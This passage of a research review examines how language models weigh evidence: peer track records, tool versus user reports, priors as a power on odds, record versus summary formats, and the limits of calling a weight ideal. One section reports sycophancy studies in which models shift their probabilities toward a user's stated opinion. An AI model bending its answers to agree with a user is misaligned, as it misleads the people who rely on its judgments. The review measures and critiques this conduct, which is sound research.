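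Telling the models to check the sources did not solve the problem. A general instruction to evaluate the sources critically had little effect. An instruction to verify that the statistics were consistent lowered the weight all six models gave to impossible statistics, but it also lowered the weight on valid ones. The researchers then gave the models a checklist of the exact errors to look for, though writing such a list requires knowing the errors in advance. The next table shows the weight given to the analyst, averaged over the three scenarios, when all the other sources disagreed.

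| Model | Valid | Impossible | Valid, with checklist | Impossible, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that the checklist produced "blanket skepticism" instead of selective distrust. This describes Opus and Sonnet, which relied much less on valid statistics too when given the checklist. But the checklist also widened the gap between the weights that every model gave to valid and impossible statistics. GPT-5.4 came close to selective distrust, reducing its weight on impossible statistics by 0.22 and on valid ones by 0.04. OLMo and Qwen gave both kinds of statistics more weight with the checklist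 than without it.

### Peers with a history

A history of right and wrong answers is more direct evidence of reliability than a name or a method, and it can provide a numerical yardstick. Suppose an observer starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After a source has been right h times out of n, the probability that it will be right next time is

(h + 1) / (n + 2)

A source that has been right five times out of five has an estimated reliability of 86%, as does one that has been right 18 times out of 20. The estimate for a source that has been right 10 times out of 20 is 50%.

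*Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models learn which peer models to trust from those peers' earlier answers. The prompt contained five past questions with each peer's answers, then a new question with the peers' new answers. It did not include the correct answers to the past questions, so the model had to work out who had been right.

In the first experiments, one of two peers had always been right and the other always wrong. The researchers rewarded two small models, Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, for answering a new question correctly, then reversed the peers' roles on that question only. A model that relied on the peers' record should have adopted the previously reliable peer's wrong answer, but accuracy changed by only −11 to +8 percentage points, which suggests that the models mostly ignored the record.

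However, the models did not ignore the peers, as accuracy fell by 30 to 68 points when both peers answered the final question wrongly. The test sets were small. The maths percentages are all multiples of 1/37, which suggests 37 questions. The largest fall after the reversal would then amount to only four questions, so the test can't rule out a modest reliance on the record.

Zhou and colleagues then split the task into two steps. The model first saw only the history and summarised how reliable each peer had been. It then saw the new question, the peers' answers and its summary, but not the history. On a coding task, this raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B from 50% to 76% and that of Llama 3.2-3B from 38% to 64%, without any training. The original single prompt had included the same history, so much of the models' difficulty had been in using that history.

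Larger models also used the peers' history when they judged the peers first. In a harder version with one reliable peer and three deceptive ones, Gemini 3 Flash answered 84% of MMLU-Pro exam questions correctly without the history and 97–98% with the two-step method. When the researchers reversed the peers' reliability, its accuracy fell to 47–67%. GPT-5-mini's fell less, from 86–88% to 79–81%, perhaps because it relied more on its own knowledge. These comparisons don't isolate the benefit of splitting the task for large models, because the single-prompt versions didn't include the history.

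Models still misjudged their peers' reliability when the past questions were hard. On MMLU-Pro, they picked out the reliable peer 82 to 100% of the time. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the larger models did so at least 85% of the time, but the small Qwen models managed only 40 to 53%, compared with 25% for guessing.

This study measures accuracy, which doesn't show whether a model gave its peers the right weight. If a peer has been right five times out of five, and its errors are spread evenly across the wrong options, the ideal shift on a ten-option question is log(9 × 6) = 3.99. A researcher could compare this with the shift in the model's own answer, but the ideal shift would also have to account for the model's uncertainty about which past answers were right.

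### From one subject to another

*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) tested how far a source's record on one subject affects a model's trust in that source on other subjects, since a good river forecaster may know little about sick cattle. Six models read about two men in a fictional village who had each made 20 weekly yes-or-no forecasts of the river's level. One had been right 18 times and the other 10. The models then rated the probability of a new claim, which was attributed to the better forecaster, the worse one or no one.

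The models' ratings of new river forecasts were 16 to 41 points higher when the better forecaster made the claim. Guan treats this difference as a measure of influence, but the forecasters' records also imply an approximate ideal. If the event has an initial probability of 50%, an ideal observer should raise that to 86% when the better forecaster predicts it and leave it at 50% when the worse one does, a difference of 36 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3.5-27B were close to this, at 38 and 41, while GPT-5 and Llama-3.3-70B were well below it, at 19 and 16. The comparison is rough because the ideal difference depends on the initial probability. It would be 43 points at 30% and 24 points at 70%.

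The men also explained events in the village, such as a summer fever. Some explanations blamed natural causes, like the goat pens, and others blamed spirits. Five models gave natural explanations 18 to 30 points more credence when they came from the better forecaster. For spiritual explanations, the difference was at most 6 points. Llama hardly used the forecasting record for either kind.

These claims have no ideal figure, because the prompt doesn't indicate how skill at forecasting a river relates to knowledge of fevers or spirits. The effect on spiritual claims may be small partly because the models considered them almost impossible from the start, but that can't explain all of it. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave spiritual claims that nobody endorsed an average probability of 3.7%. Applying the ideal shift for the better forecaster's river claims, 1.85 in log-odds, would have raised that to about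 20%. The measured difference between the two forecasters was 0.3 points.

Guan tested the same explanation by telling the models that they had always lived in the village and that everyone there knew spirits existed. Spiritual claims then started at 26 to 63%. Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5 still used the record much more for natural explanations than for spiritual ones, with differences of 25 to 27 points compared with 5 to 9. Qwen now used it about equally for both, so its earlier results probably did reflect the low probability it had given the spiritual claims.

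The better forecaster's explanation of his success also affected the models' judgments. In the original version, his record had 5 to 18 points less effect on natural explanations when he said a river spirit showed him the future than when he said he read a measuring post, although his forecasts were just as accurate. Crediting the spirit gave him almost no extra authority about spirits. In the version where spirits existed, crediting a spirit instead of the post raised the record's effect on Sonnet's credence in his spiritual explanations from 3 points to 14. For Qwen, this effect rose from 8 to 20, but the effect on natural explanations rose by a similar amount, from 3 to 18, so crediting a spirit did not make Qwen trust him more about spirits in particular.

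## New evidence against what the model already believes

A language model often favors one answer even without the evidence in the prompt. An ideal observer treats this prior as one more cue, so a report that contradicts it creates a conflict like the one between a photograph and a passage. An experimenter can't set the prior directly, but can measure it by asking the question without the report.

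*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) made an early version of this comparison. When a model's own answer was right and the supplied text was wrong, Claude Opus kept its answer 59% of the time, GPT-4o 33% and Llama-3 21%. These percentages depend on both how sure each model was and how much weight it gave its own belief.

### A power on the prior odds

Kawada and Kellis separate the two with an equation for the odds of a proposed answer against any alternative:

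final odds = (prior odds)^power × boost

The equation raises the prior odds, which are the odds before the report, to a power, then multiplies the result by a boost for the answer the report proposes. Under Bayes' rule, the power is 1 and the boost depends only on the source. A power below 1 pulls the prior odds toward even, so the model discounts what it already believed, and with a power of 0 the prior has no influence. On the log-odds scale, the power is an evidence weight on the model's prior.

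Their example is 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127. A calculator reports 137. Checking only the last digit would miss this error, though it would catch 138. Suppose a model assigns 127 a hundred times the probability of 137 and 100,000 times the probability of 138, and that the calculator's report multiplies the odds of the reported answer by 1,000. An ideal observer would accept 137, at odds of 10 to 1 over 127, but would reject 138, at odds of 1 to 100. If the model instead raises the prior odds to the power of 0.4, the odds in favour of 127 shrink to about 6 to 1 over 137 and 100 to 1 over 138. The model would then accept either report, 137 at about 160 to 1 and 138 at 10 to 1.

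To measure the power, Kawada and Kellis gave multi-step arithmetic problems to nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. With no report in the prompt, they first recorded the probability of several candidate answers to each problem, such as the correct answer plus 1, 10, 11 or 90. Then they proposed one candidate, either as a tool's output or in a sentence from the user, and measured its log-odds against the correct answer. The power is the slope of the final log-odds on the initial log-odds across the candidates for one problem, so differences in difficulty between problems can't produce it.

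The power was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models. In other subjects, including word problems, logic puzzles and physics, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.69. Qwen3.5 discounted its prior to a similar degree in Barua and colleagues' experiment with images and text.

The source of the proposal affected the power as well as the boost. In every model, the power was lower when the proposal came from a tool (0.00 to 0.44) than when it came from a user (0.30 to 0.85). Gemma-4-E4B had a power of 0.60 with a user and 0.00 with a tool, so a tool's output erased its earlier preferences among the answers. An ideal observer that trusted calculators more than users would give calculators a larger boost but keep the power at 1 for both. Merely claiming to have used a calculator also had an effect, as all nine models accepted wrong answers more often after "my calculator showed" than after "I believe the answer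 is".

A power below 1 is not necessarily a mistake. On most of the problems in one analysis, the model's most common wrong answer had a higher initial probability than the correct one, by a median factor of 18 to about 15,000, depending on the model. The model could sometimes solve these problems unaided, so the larger factors are probably exaggerated, and a power below 1 would partly correct them. Measurement error may also lower the estimated power, because the initial probability of an answer agreed only moderately with other measures of the model's support for it, and noise in a predictor pulls a slope toward zero. Neither explanation accounts for the difference between tools and users, because the initial probabilities were the same for both.

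In Guo and colleagues' experiment, hints shifted the log-odds by a roughly constant amount, which corresponds to a power near 1. Their models wrote out their reasoning before answering, whereas Kawada and Kellis estimated the power from the probabilities of immediate answers, which may explain why the results differ.

When several reports arrive in turn, a power below 1 applies again with each one. With a power of 0.4, the original prior has a power of 0.16 after two reports, and the second report also discounts the effect of the first. Two agreeing reports should therefore have less effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Kawada and Kellis found a shortfall of 39 to 71% of the first report's effect, compared with 47 to 91% predicted from the measured powers. When two reports conflicted, the later one had more influence, whereas an ideal observer would give the same answer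 in either order. Repeating a report exactly added little, unlike repeating the tables in Schuster and colleagues' experiment.

### Sources that share the model's mistakes

Suppose two calculators are each wrong on 10% of problems. One makes arbitrary errors, and the other makes the errors that the model itself tends to make. The second calculator does more harm because the model already gives those wrong answers higher odds, so it needs less evidence to accept them.

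Kawada and Kellis had each model attempt every problem 48 times and noted its most common wrong answer. They then proposed either that answer or a wrong value that the model had not given but that was about as far from the correct answer. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own typical error 65% of the time and the other values 6% of the time. At those rates, it would accept a wrong answer on 6.5% of all problems from the calculator that shares its errors and on about 0.6% from the other calculator. The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models accepted their own typical errors 99% of the time and the other values 63 to 66% of the time. The gap was only 6 percentage points for Qwen3-4B, which accepted nearly everything.

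An ideal observer would also be more vulnerable to errors it finds plausible, so this vulnerability alone isn't evidence of bad weighting. If the observer knew that a source made the same mistakes, it would give that source less weight, because clustered errors make a report weaker evidence. The prompts did not describe the sources' errors, so the models had no basis for this adjustment.

The effect of a wrong report also depended on how well the models could solve the problem alone. On the hardest problems, a slightly wrong report raised accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%, perhaps because it brought the models close to the correct answer. On problems that the models solved 76% of the time unaided, the same kind of report lowered accuracy to 22%. A source with a fixed accuracy can therefore help a model on hard problems and harm it on easy ones. An ideal observer would never expect to lose accuracy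 by reading a report, because it could ignore any report weaker than its own evidence.

### Adopting answers that the model rejects elsewhere

A model could avoid accepting a wrong answer by checking a proposed answer before using it. Kawada and Kellis tested this with logic puzzles made of clauses such as "A or B or not C". A solution assigns true or false to each letter so that every clause is true. Finding a solution can be hard, but checking one only requires going through the clauses.

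In one set of trials, twelve models judged whether proposed solutions to puzzles were valid. When they could write out their working, eleven of them rejected at least 90% of the invalid solutions, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 73%. In separate trials, the researchers proposed the same solutions and asked the models to solve the puzzles. The models adopted 93 to 100% of the solutions they had rejected. Qwen3-32B rejected every invalid solution when judging and adopted every one when solving.

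The results show that the models usually fail to check, but are weaker evidence that they override their own verdicts. The rejection and the adoption happened in different conversations, and without written working, five of the models rejected fewer than 3% of the same invalid solutions. A model that answers a puzzle immediately may therefore have no correct verdict to override, much like the models that overlooked impossible statistics in Pradhan and Goley's message threads. The rejection rates also come from invalid solutions alone, so a model that called everything invalid would score 100%. A separate test on single clauses is better evidence of ability, because guessing would score 50% and eleven models scored between 67 and 100%.

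The same gap appeared in physics and molecular biology problems. Where the models could check answers reasonably well, they adopted between 42 and 99% of the wrong answers they had rejected. Most models wrote almost no working before answering, although they had room for 4,096 tokens. The exception was Gemma-4-31B, which adopted 93% of wrong answers when it had to answer at once, 45% when its working was short and 21% when it was long. A correct rejection clearly reduced adoption in only one kind of task, giving the complementary strand of a piece of DNA, where checking is easiest.

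Some models also seem to detect errors without using that information. Kawada and Kellis could often tell from the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B whether a proposed number had the correct last digit. When they strengthened or weakened this signal, Gemma's acceptance rate ranged from 37% to 53%, while Llama's hardly changed. The signal was at least as clear in Llama, so the models differed in how much it affected their answers.

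### A user's opinion against Bayes' rule

Models also change their answers to agree with the person they are talking to, which researchers call *sycophancy*. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tests whether these changes follow Bayes' rule. It compares each model with its own stated probabilities, so the test doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

Suppose a model reads part of a negotiation and is asked whether it will end in a deal. It gives a deal a probability of 40%. It also says that a certain piece of evidence, such as a new concession, would have a probability of 60% if there is going to be a deal and 20% if there isn't. Bayes' rule then gives a deal a probability of

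0.6 × 0.4 / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 67%

once the concession occurs. The researchers compare this with the probability that the model states after reading about the concession. They ask again after adding that a named third person believes there will be a deal, and once more with "I believe" in place of the name. They repeated the test with questions about whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable.

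The user's opinion raised the log-odds of the answer it favoured by an average of 0.15 in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.16 in Llama 3.2 1B, with four other models in between. The shift was 0.40 in GPT-4o mini, where a third person's opinion produced a shift of 0.32. In Llama 3.2 1B, a third person's opinion had almost no effect, so nearly all of the shift depended on the opinion being the user's.

Atwell and colleagues treat the extra shift when the opinion is the user's rather than a third person's as sycophancy, which is reasonable unless users are better informed than the third person. The total shift is harder to judge because their Bayesian calculation includes the concession but not the opinion, which amounts to assuming the opinion is uninformative. On a yes-or-no question, a shift of 0.15 would be ideal if the user were right 54% of the time, and a shift of 1.16 if the user were right 76%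 of the time. The prompts don't specify how accurate the user is, so shifts of this size could be justified.

The researchers also report that sycophancy increased the error of models that had already moved too far toward an answer, and usually reduced the error of models that had not moved far enough. The increase was guaranteed because they selected cases in which the model's probability was already above the Bayesian figure and the user's opinion raised it further. Over all cases, the opinion changed the typical error by between −3 and +6 percentage points. The typical error without any opinion was already 20 to 45 points, so the models' stated probabilities were far from consistent even then.

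Training made Llama 3.2 1B treat the two kinds of opinion more alike. Atwell and colleagues trained it on whichever of its own answers best followed Bayes' rule, with the same target answer whether or not the prompt included an opinion. This should have taught it to ignore both kinds. The additional effect of the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the effect of the third person rose from about zero to 0.66.

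### What a belief is worth in observations

The current strength of a belief doesn't show how easily new evidence should change it. Suppose an observer starts by treating every probability of heads as equally likely. After one head in two tosses, or 20 heads in 40, it gives the next toss a 50% chance of heads. If 12 of the next 16 tosses are heads, that estimate rises to 70% in the first case but only to 57% in the second.

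In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li and colleagues measure this difference as a belief's *worth in observations*, the number of new observations that the belief counts for when the two are combined. They give a model old tosses with various shares of heads, add 16 new tosses of which 25% or 75% are heads, and fit the equation

final estimate = c + a × old share of heads + s × new share of heads

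The worth of the old belief is then

worth = 16 × a / s

For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses, a is 64/82 and s is 16/82, so the worth is 64. When Qwen3.5-397B received a summary of 64 tosses, a was 0.23 and s was 0.42, so the worth was about 9. The model's cue weight for the old tosses against the 16 new ones was 0.35, while the ideal was 0.80. If a model pulls all its estimates toward 50%, the ratio of a to s stays the same because both shrink by the same factor.

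The researchers presented the 64 tosses either as a *record*, which lists every outcome in order, or as a *summary*, which gives only the number of heads and tails. The two are equivalent for an ideal observer. They asked for the estimate either as the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or as the probability that the next toss is heads. For nine open models answering without reasoning, the 64 tosses were worth between 20 and 53 new tosses as a record and between 9 and 151 as a summary. The table gives the worth for four of these models and three proprietary ones.

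| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 67 | 49 | 72 | 39 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 59 | 59 | 58 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66 | 66 | 66 | 66 |

The largest open models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 were close to 64 with both forms of evidence, though Opus 5.5 reasoned before answering on 98% of the prompts. The open and proprietary models aren't directly comparable, because the open ones completed a reply that the researchers had begun, while the proprietary ones answered an ordinary message. When Qwen3-32B answered an ordinary message about the next toss, its figures fell from 53 and 42 to 30 and 23.

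The direction of the error also varied by model. If an application replaced a long history with a summary to save space, Qwen3.8-27B would revise its belief more slowly and GPT-6 Sol more quickly.

A worth can also be an average of very different responses. When asked about the next 100 tosses after a summary and new evidence, Qwen3-235B repeated the old proportion unchanged in 74% of its answers. Its worth of 100 therefore combines trials where it ignored the new tosses with trials where it used them. This resembles switching between cues, and the model may not have treated the summary as 100 tosses on any single trial.

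### Why two readouts of one belief disagree

An ideal observer would use the same probability to predict the next toss and to estimate the number of heads in the next hundred, but a language model's answers can differ depending on how researchers measure its belief. Li and colleagues compared the models' stated estimates with the probability the models assigned to "H" as the next symbol in the sequence.

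For Llama-3.1-8B, the two readouts responded to different kinds of evidence. Raising the share of heads in a record of 64 tosses from 25% to 75% increased the probability of "H" by 37 percentage points but the estimate for the next 100 tosses by only 1. When a source instead reported a probability of heads, raising that figure from 25% to 75% hardly changed the probability of "H" but increased the estimate by almost 50 points.

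The likely reason is that each readout can use some kinds of text more directly than others. A model can continue a list of outcomes by following its pattern, and it can answer a question about a percentage by repeating one from the prompt, but it has to count to turn a list into a percentage. Before Qwen3-8B counted the heads in writing, its stated estimate rose only a fifth as much as the share of heads in the record. Afterward, its estimate followed the record almost exactly. Larger models had a smaller gap even without written counting.

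How firmly a model held a belief also depended on the question. Llama-3.1-8B did not revise a reported probability when asked about the next 100 tosses, but when asked about the next toss, it gave the same report as much weight as 54 observations. An estimate of a belief's weight therefore applies only to the question used to measure it.

Li and colleagues propose that a model recalculates the strength of its belief from the text in front of it each time it answers, rather than keeping a running total of its evidence. When they prevented Llama-3.1-8B from looking back at the first 48 of a record's 64 outcomes, the record's influence on the current prediction fell to 34% of its original size and its worth fell to 29%. This fits the proposal but doesn't rule out that the model also keeps a total.

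Another test changed the model's belief without changing the text. The researchers altered the model's internal activity so that it made the prediction it would have made after a different record. If a belief's strength comes from rereading the text, new tosses should quickly undo this change. After 16 new tosses, at most 12% of the change remained in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 42% of the effect of a real record, and Qwen3-8B gave a similar result. In Qwen3.8-27B, 34 to 61% of the change remained, compared with 29% for a real record. The rereading explanation therefore fits the two smaller models better. Qwen3.8-27B may differ because most of its layers carry information forward in a different way.

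### Writing out the counts

Reasoning removed most of the difference between records and summaries. Li and colleagues asked three Qwen models about the next toss, with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, 64 tosses counted as much as 17 to 30 new tosses when given as a record, and as much as 16 to 107 when given as a summary. With reasoning, they counted as much as 58 to 67 new tosses in either form.

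The written reasoning shows how this happened. After receiving new tosses, the models usually wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated a single proportion from the total, so each old toss counted as much as each new one.

The models had the most trouble counting a long list. After a record of 64 tosses, 64 to 79% of the final answers matched the true total, compared with 94 to 99% after a summary. The answers followed the written count even when it was wrong. For example, Qwen3-32B counted 26 heads instead of 27 and answered 41% instead of 42%. When Qwen3.8-27B's written and true counts implied different answers, it gave the one based on the written count in 179 of 183 cases. Counting also made the answers longer, with those based on a record taking more than twice as many tokens as those based on a summary.

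When a source stated the probability of heads, the prompt contained no old tosses to count, so reasoning did not produce the same agreement. The three models treated the statement as worth only 3 to 9 observations and used it in different ways. Qwen3.8-27B usually answered from the new tosses alone. Qwen3-32B most often calculated the probability that the source was right. Qwen3.5-122B either ignored the source or averaged its figure with the new tosses, using the source's stated accuracy as the weight.

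## What a measured weight cannot show

A cue weight of 0.3 means that a model's answers move, on average, three tenths as far as the cue does. We can't tell from the weight how the model arrived at those answers, or whether the cue should have had more influence. A better experiment can settle some of these questions, but others depend on beliefs and computations that we can't observe in the answers.

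### Switching and averaging

Suppose a picture puts a marker at 0.60 and the accompanying sentence puts it at 0.50. One model gives the picture a weight of 0.3 on every trial and answers 0.53. Another follows the picture on 30% of trials and the sentence on the rest. Its average answer is also 0.53, so both models have a measured weight of 0.3.

Their answers scatter differently. If the switching model reads both cues perfectly, its answers are 0.07 above the average on 30% of trials and 0.03 below it on the rest, which gives a variance of

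0.3 × 0.07² + 0.7 × 0.03² = 0.0021

A conflict of size d between the cues adds nothing to the variance if the model averages them, but adds w(1 − w)d² if the model switches between them, where w is the share of trials on which it follows the first cue.

If the models also misread each cue with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.05, the averaging model's answers have a standard deviation of 0.038 whether or not the cues conflict. The switching model's answers have a standard deviation of 0.050 when the cues agree and 0.068 when they differ by 0.1. About 80 trials of each kind would give a researcher an 80% chance of detecting this increase. *The Development of Audio-Visual Integration for Temporal Judgements* makes the same prediction for people who count flashes while hearing a different number of beeps.

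Jones suggests looking at the full distribution of answers. When people point to the source of a flash and a beep that came from different places, those who switch produce two clusters of answers, and those with constant weights produce a single bell curve. If the conflict is small, however, the clusters overlap. A 30/70 mixture has two visible peaks only if the conflict is at least 2.7 times the standard deviation of the reading errors. That is about 1.9 just noticeable differences, close to the usual maximum in perception experiments. Switching can be easier to detect in a language model that copies numbers from the prompt, as many of Xie and Alanwar's models did, because copies of a number have exactly the same value.

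Extra scatter doesn't always mean that an observer failed to combine the cues. *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference* considers observers who use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each answer but choose their answers in different ways. Some choose at random in proportion to the probabilities, much as a language model does at a temperature of 1. For the two instruments that measured a rod, the best estimate has a variance of 0.8. An observer who drew a random length from the correct probabilities would add another 0.8, for a total of 1.6. This is worse than the variance of 1 from using the better instrument alone, even though the observer combined the readings perfectly. Conflict trials would still distinguish this observer from one who switches, because this observer's scatter doesn't grow with the conflict.

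Switching is harder to detect when the answer is a choice, since no answer lies between the options. *Limited cue integration in metacognitive control decisions* proposes a test of whether people combine features when they choose words to study again, but people who switch between features would pass it too. The test is whether someone who prefers abstract words and emotionally neutral ones chooses words with both features more often than words with only one. Someone who considers one feature at a time, each equally often, and chooses 80% of the words that have it and 20% of those that don't, will choose 80% of the words with both features and 50% of those with only one.

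A more informative test is whether two agreeing cues have more effect than the better one alone. If either cue by itself raises an answer's probability from 50% to 80%, adding their log-odds raises it to 94%, while switching between them leaves it at 80%.

### Different rules with similar results

An improvement in performance reveals little about how an observer combines cues. Seven of Jones's 14 decision rules are consistent with a 25% improvement in sensitivity from a second cue. Sensitivity is how well an observer distinguishes a signal from background noise. In one of the seven rules, the observer makes a separate decision from each cue and reports a signal if either decision is yes. This rule involves no weighting, but with two equally informative cues it can improve sensitivity by about 25%, compared with 41% for the best weighted sum. Distinguishing this rule from reliance on a single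 cue takes at least 400 trials.

Measuring the weights as well rules out more possibilities. But Jones points out that the ideal weights depend on where the noise enters. If it enters after the observer adds the cues, equal weights are ideal for detecting a signal, even when one cue is more informative on its own. A researcher who assumed the noise came earlier would wrongly judge those weights to be suboptimal.

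Jones notes an exception that is useful for testing language models. If the experimenter adds enough noise to the cues themselves, the observer's own errors hardly matter and the ideal weights are known. The experimenter can do this by putting instrument readings in the prompt, with errors drawn from a chosen distribution.

An observer can also perform close to the ideal without combining cues. Scheller and Nardini simulated 18 observers who always followed their better cue, which was three times as precise as the other. The observers' precision with both cues did not differ significantly from the ideal prediction. At that ratio, ideal combination reduces the standard deviation by only 5% compared with following the better cue, too little to distinguish the two strategies.

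A model that combines cues perfectly can also appear to fall short of the ideal. Aston and colleagues show that noise in giving a response can make the calculated ideal impossible to reach. Suppose that a model's answers to each cue alone have a variance of 0.0025, of which 0.0010 comes from rounding the final answer. The usual calculation gives an ideal variance of 0.00125 with both cues. But combining the cues can only halve the other 0.0015, so the lowest possible variance is 0.00175. Even with perfect combination, the model's standard deviation would be 18% larger than the calculated ideal.

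Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev and Denison, 2018) reviews evidence that people depart from ideal behaviour in many perceptual tasks. When people judge which way a pattern tilts, the group average is usually close to unbiased. But when Rahnev and Denison reanalysed one such experiment with 17 people, they found a significant bias in 57 of the 68 individual sessions. Similarly, a model's average weight over many questions could be ideal even if the model relied too much on a source for half of them and too little for the rest.

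### Beliefs that would make a weight ideal

Even a researcher who knew exactly how a model combined its evidence would need to know what the model believed about its sources before judging the weights. Suppose a prompt says that a source is right 95% of the time on questions with four options. An observer who accepts this should shift the log-odds of the named answer by 4.04. Another observer thinks there is only a 50% chance that the statement is true, and that otherwise the source is guessing. The source's overall probability of being right is then

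0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.60

and the ideal shift is log(3 × 0.60 / 0.40) = 1.50. A researcher who expected 4.04 would give this observer an evidence weight of 0.37 and conclude that it underuses the source, although it follows Bayes' rule exactly.

Distrust can also justify a positive shift when the stated accuracy is below chance. If that figure is 5%, an observer who half believes it and otherwise assumes the source is guessing should still shift away from the named answer, by 0.64. But if the observer assumes that the source is right 75% of the time when the figure is false, the overall probability that the source is right is 40%, and the ideal shift is +0.69. Distrust therefore justifies a positive shift only if the observer also thinks that sources are usually better than chance.

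Beliefs of this kind could explain much of Qwen's behaviour in Guo and colleagues' experiment, where the model moved toward an answer even when told in the prompt that the predictor was never right. The table compares Qwen's shifts with those of an ideal observer who gives the stated accuracy only a 25% chance of being true and otherwise assumes that the predictor is right 95% of the time.

| Stated accuracy | Distrustful ideal observer | Qwen |
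|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.01 | 2.00 |
| 1% | 2.02 | 2.83 |
| 5% | 2.07 | 2.53 |
| 25% | 2.34 | 2.70 |
| 50% | 2.74 | 2.89 |
| 75% | 3.30 | 3.30 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 |
| 100% | 4.34 | 4.41 |

The match is close from 50% upward and at 0%. It is worse at 1% and 5%, where Qwen's shift falls as the stated accuracy rises, which this observer's shift would never do. A similar observer, which gives the statement an 8% chance of being true and assumes an accuracy of 70%, comes within 0.3 of all Gemma's shifts. These beliefs are strange, and nothing shows that the models hold them. But we can't tell from the shifts alone whether a model ignores most of what the prompt says about a source or reads it and doesn't believe it.

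Rahnev and Denison describe a general form of this problem. Under the complete class theorem in statistics, researchers can find a prior that makes any given decision rule ideal. Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, point out that the ideal answer depends only on the product of the prior, the likelihood and how bad each error would be, so a change in one can cancel a change in another. A birdwatcher may give the same report, a raven instead of a crow, because ravens are four times as common in the area, because the photograph fits a raven four times as well, or because missing a raven would be four times as bad.

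This freedom, taken far enough, makes the word "ideal" almost meaningless. In Rahnev and Denison's extreme example, an observer closes her eyes and chooses at random. Her choices are ideal for someone with no information, so they would count as ideal under a definition that considers only the decision rule.

Ravikiran and Vohra found that models abandoned a correct answer 41% of the time when an expert endorsed a wrong one, but only 12.5% of the time when a majority did. They present these figures as a measure of how unstable the answers are and don't claim that all deference is irrational. Whether an expert should count for more than a majority depends on how accurate the expert is, how large the majority is and whether its members judged independently.

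### How far tests can restrict those beliefs

Defenders of Bayesian explanations reply that a general framework typically can't be falsified but a model of a particular phenomenon can, an argument quoted in *A Biased Bayesian Inference for Decision-Making and Cognitive Control*. Rahnev and Denison also value such models, provided that researchers then test the models' assumptions. Their example is the finding that slow-moving objects seem even slower at low contrast. One explanation is that people expect most things to move slowly and rely on this prior when they can't see well. Later experiments found that fast objects can seem faster than they are at low contrast, which this prior does not predict.

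The half-believing observer can also be tested. If it learns that the source answered one earlier question correctly, its probability that the 95% figure is true rises from 50% to 79%, and the ideal shift for the next report rises from 1.50 to 2.51. After five correct answers out of five, the shift should be 4.02. A model that gives every source about a third of the proper weight would not show these increases.

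Researchers could test the explanation for Qwen by asking it how accurate the predictor is and by removing the stated accuracy from the prompt. Without a stated accuracy, an observer that assumes 95% by default should shift by about 4.04.

A separate measurement can help more than additional data. Acerbi and colleagues simulated an experiment in which people reproduce time intervals, to see whether researchers could recover the prior behind the responses. With 500 trials in each of two conditions, the recovered prior was too narrow, because the responses weren't enough to distinguish errors in perceiving an interval from errors in reproducing it. Using all 1,000 trials in one condition improved the result only slightly. Measuring the reproduction errors separately removed most of the ambiguity. In a second simulation, on the perception of speed, the prior was recoverable even without extra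 measurements. The remaining ambiguity therefore depends on the task, and researchers can estimate it by simulation before running the experiment.

Experimenters can also change the conditions and see whether the observer adapts without further practice. Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, had people learn where a hidden target was likely to be and combine this with a cloud of dots centred on it. They later introduced a more widely scattered cloud. Someone who uses Bayes' rule should immediately rely less on the new cloud than on the earlier ones, while someone who has only memorised a good response to each familiar combination has no learned response to use.

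*Are we really Bayesian?* argues that closeness to the ideal is a poor measure of whether people transfer what they learned, because they may transfer it even if they learned it inaccurately. Using a score designed to avoid this problem, it found significant but incomplete transfer in two perceptual tasks.

Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, used the fact that different pairs of priors and costs can call for the same ideal responses. They moved people between such pairs. People who have only learned which responses work have no reason to change, but those who track the prior and the cost separately have to relearn both and may respond differently for a while. The results supported the Bayesian account for judging time intervals but not for adjusting movements to rotated visual feedback, although researchers had explained both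 tasks in the same way.

These methods can't rule out every set of beliefs that might justify a model's weights, but they do reduce the possibilities. If a model's estimate of a source's accuracy, its response to the source and its response after checking the source all fit the same beliefs, a researcher has good grounds for attributing those beliefs to it. If they don't fit, the model is inconsistent, whatever the source's true accuracy. Barua and colleagues' finding that a model's weights carried over to new kinds of damage also narrows the possible explanations, although it is about whether the weights are stable, not whether they are justified.

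### Conflicts that look like tricks

A researcher has to make cues disagree to measure their weights, and the disagreement may change how the observer treats the cues. Experiments on people avoid this problem by keeping the disagreement too small to notice, as *The influence of intersensory discrepancy on visuo-haptic integration* explains.

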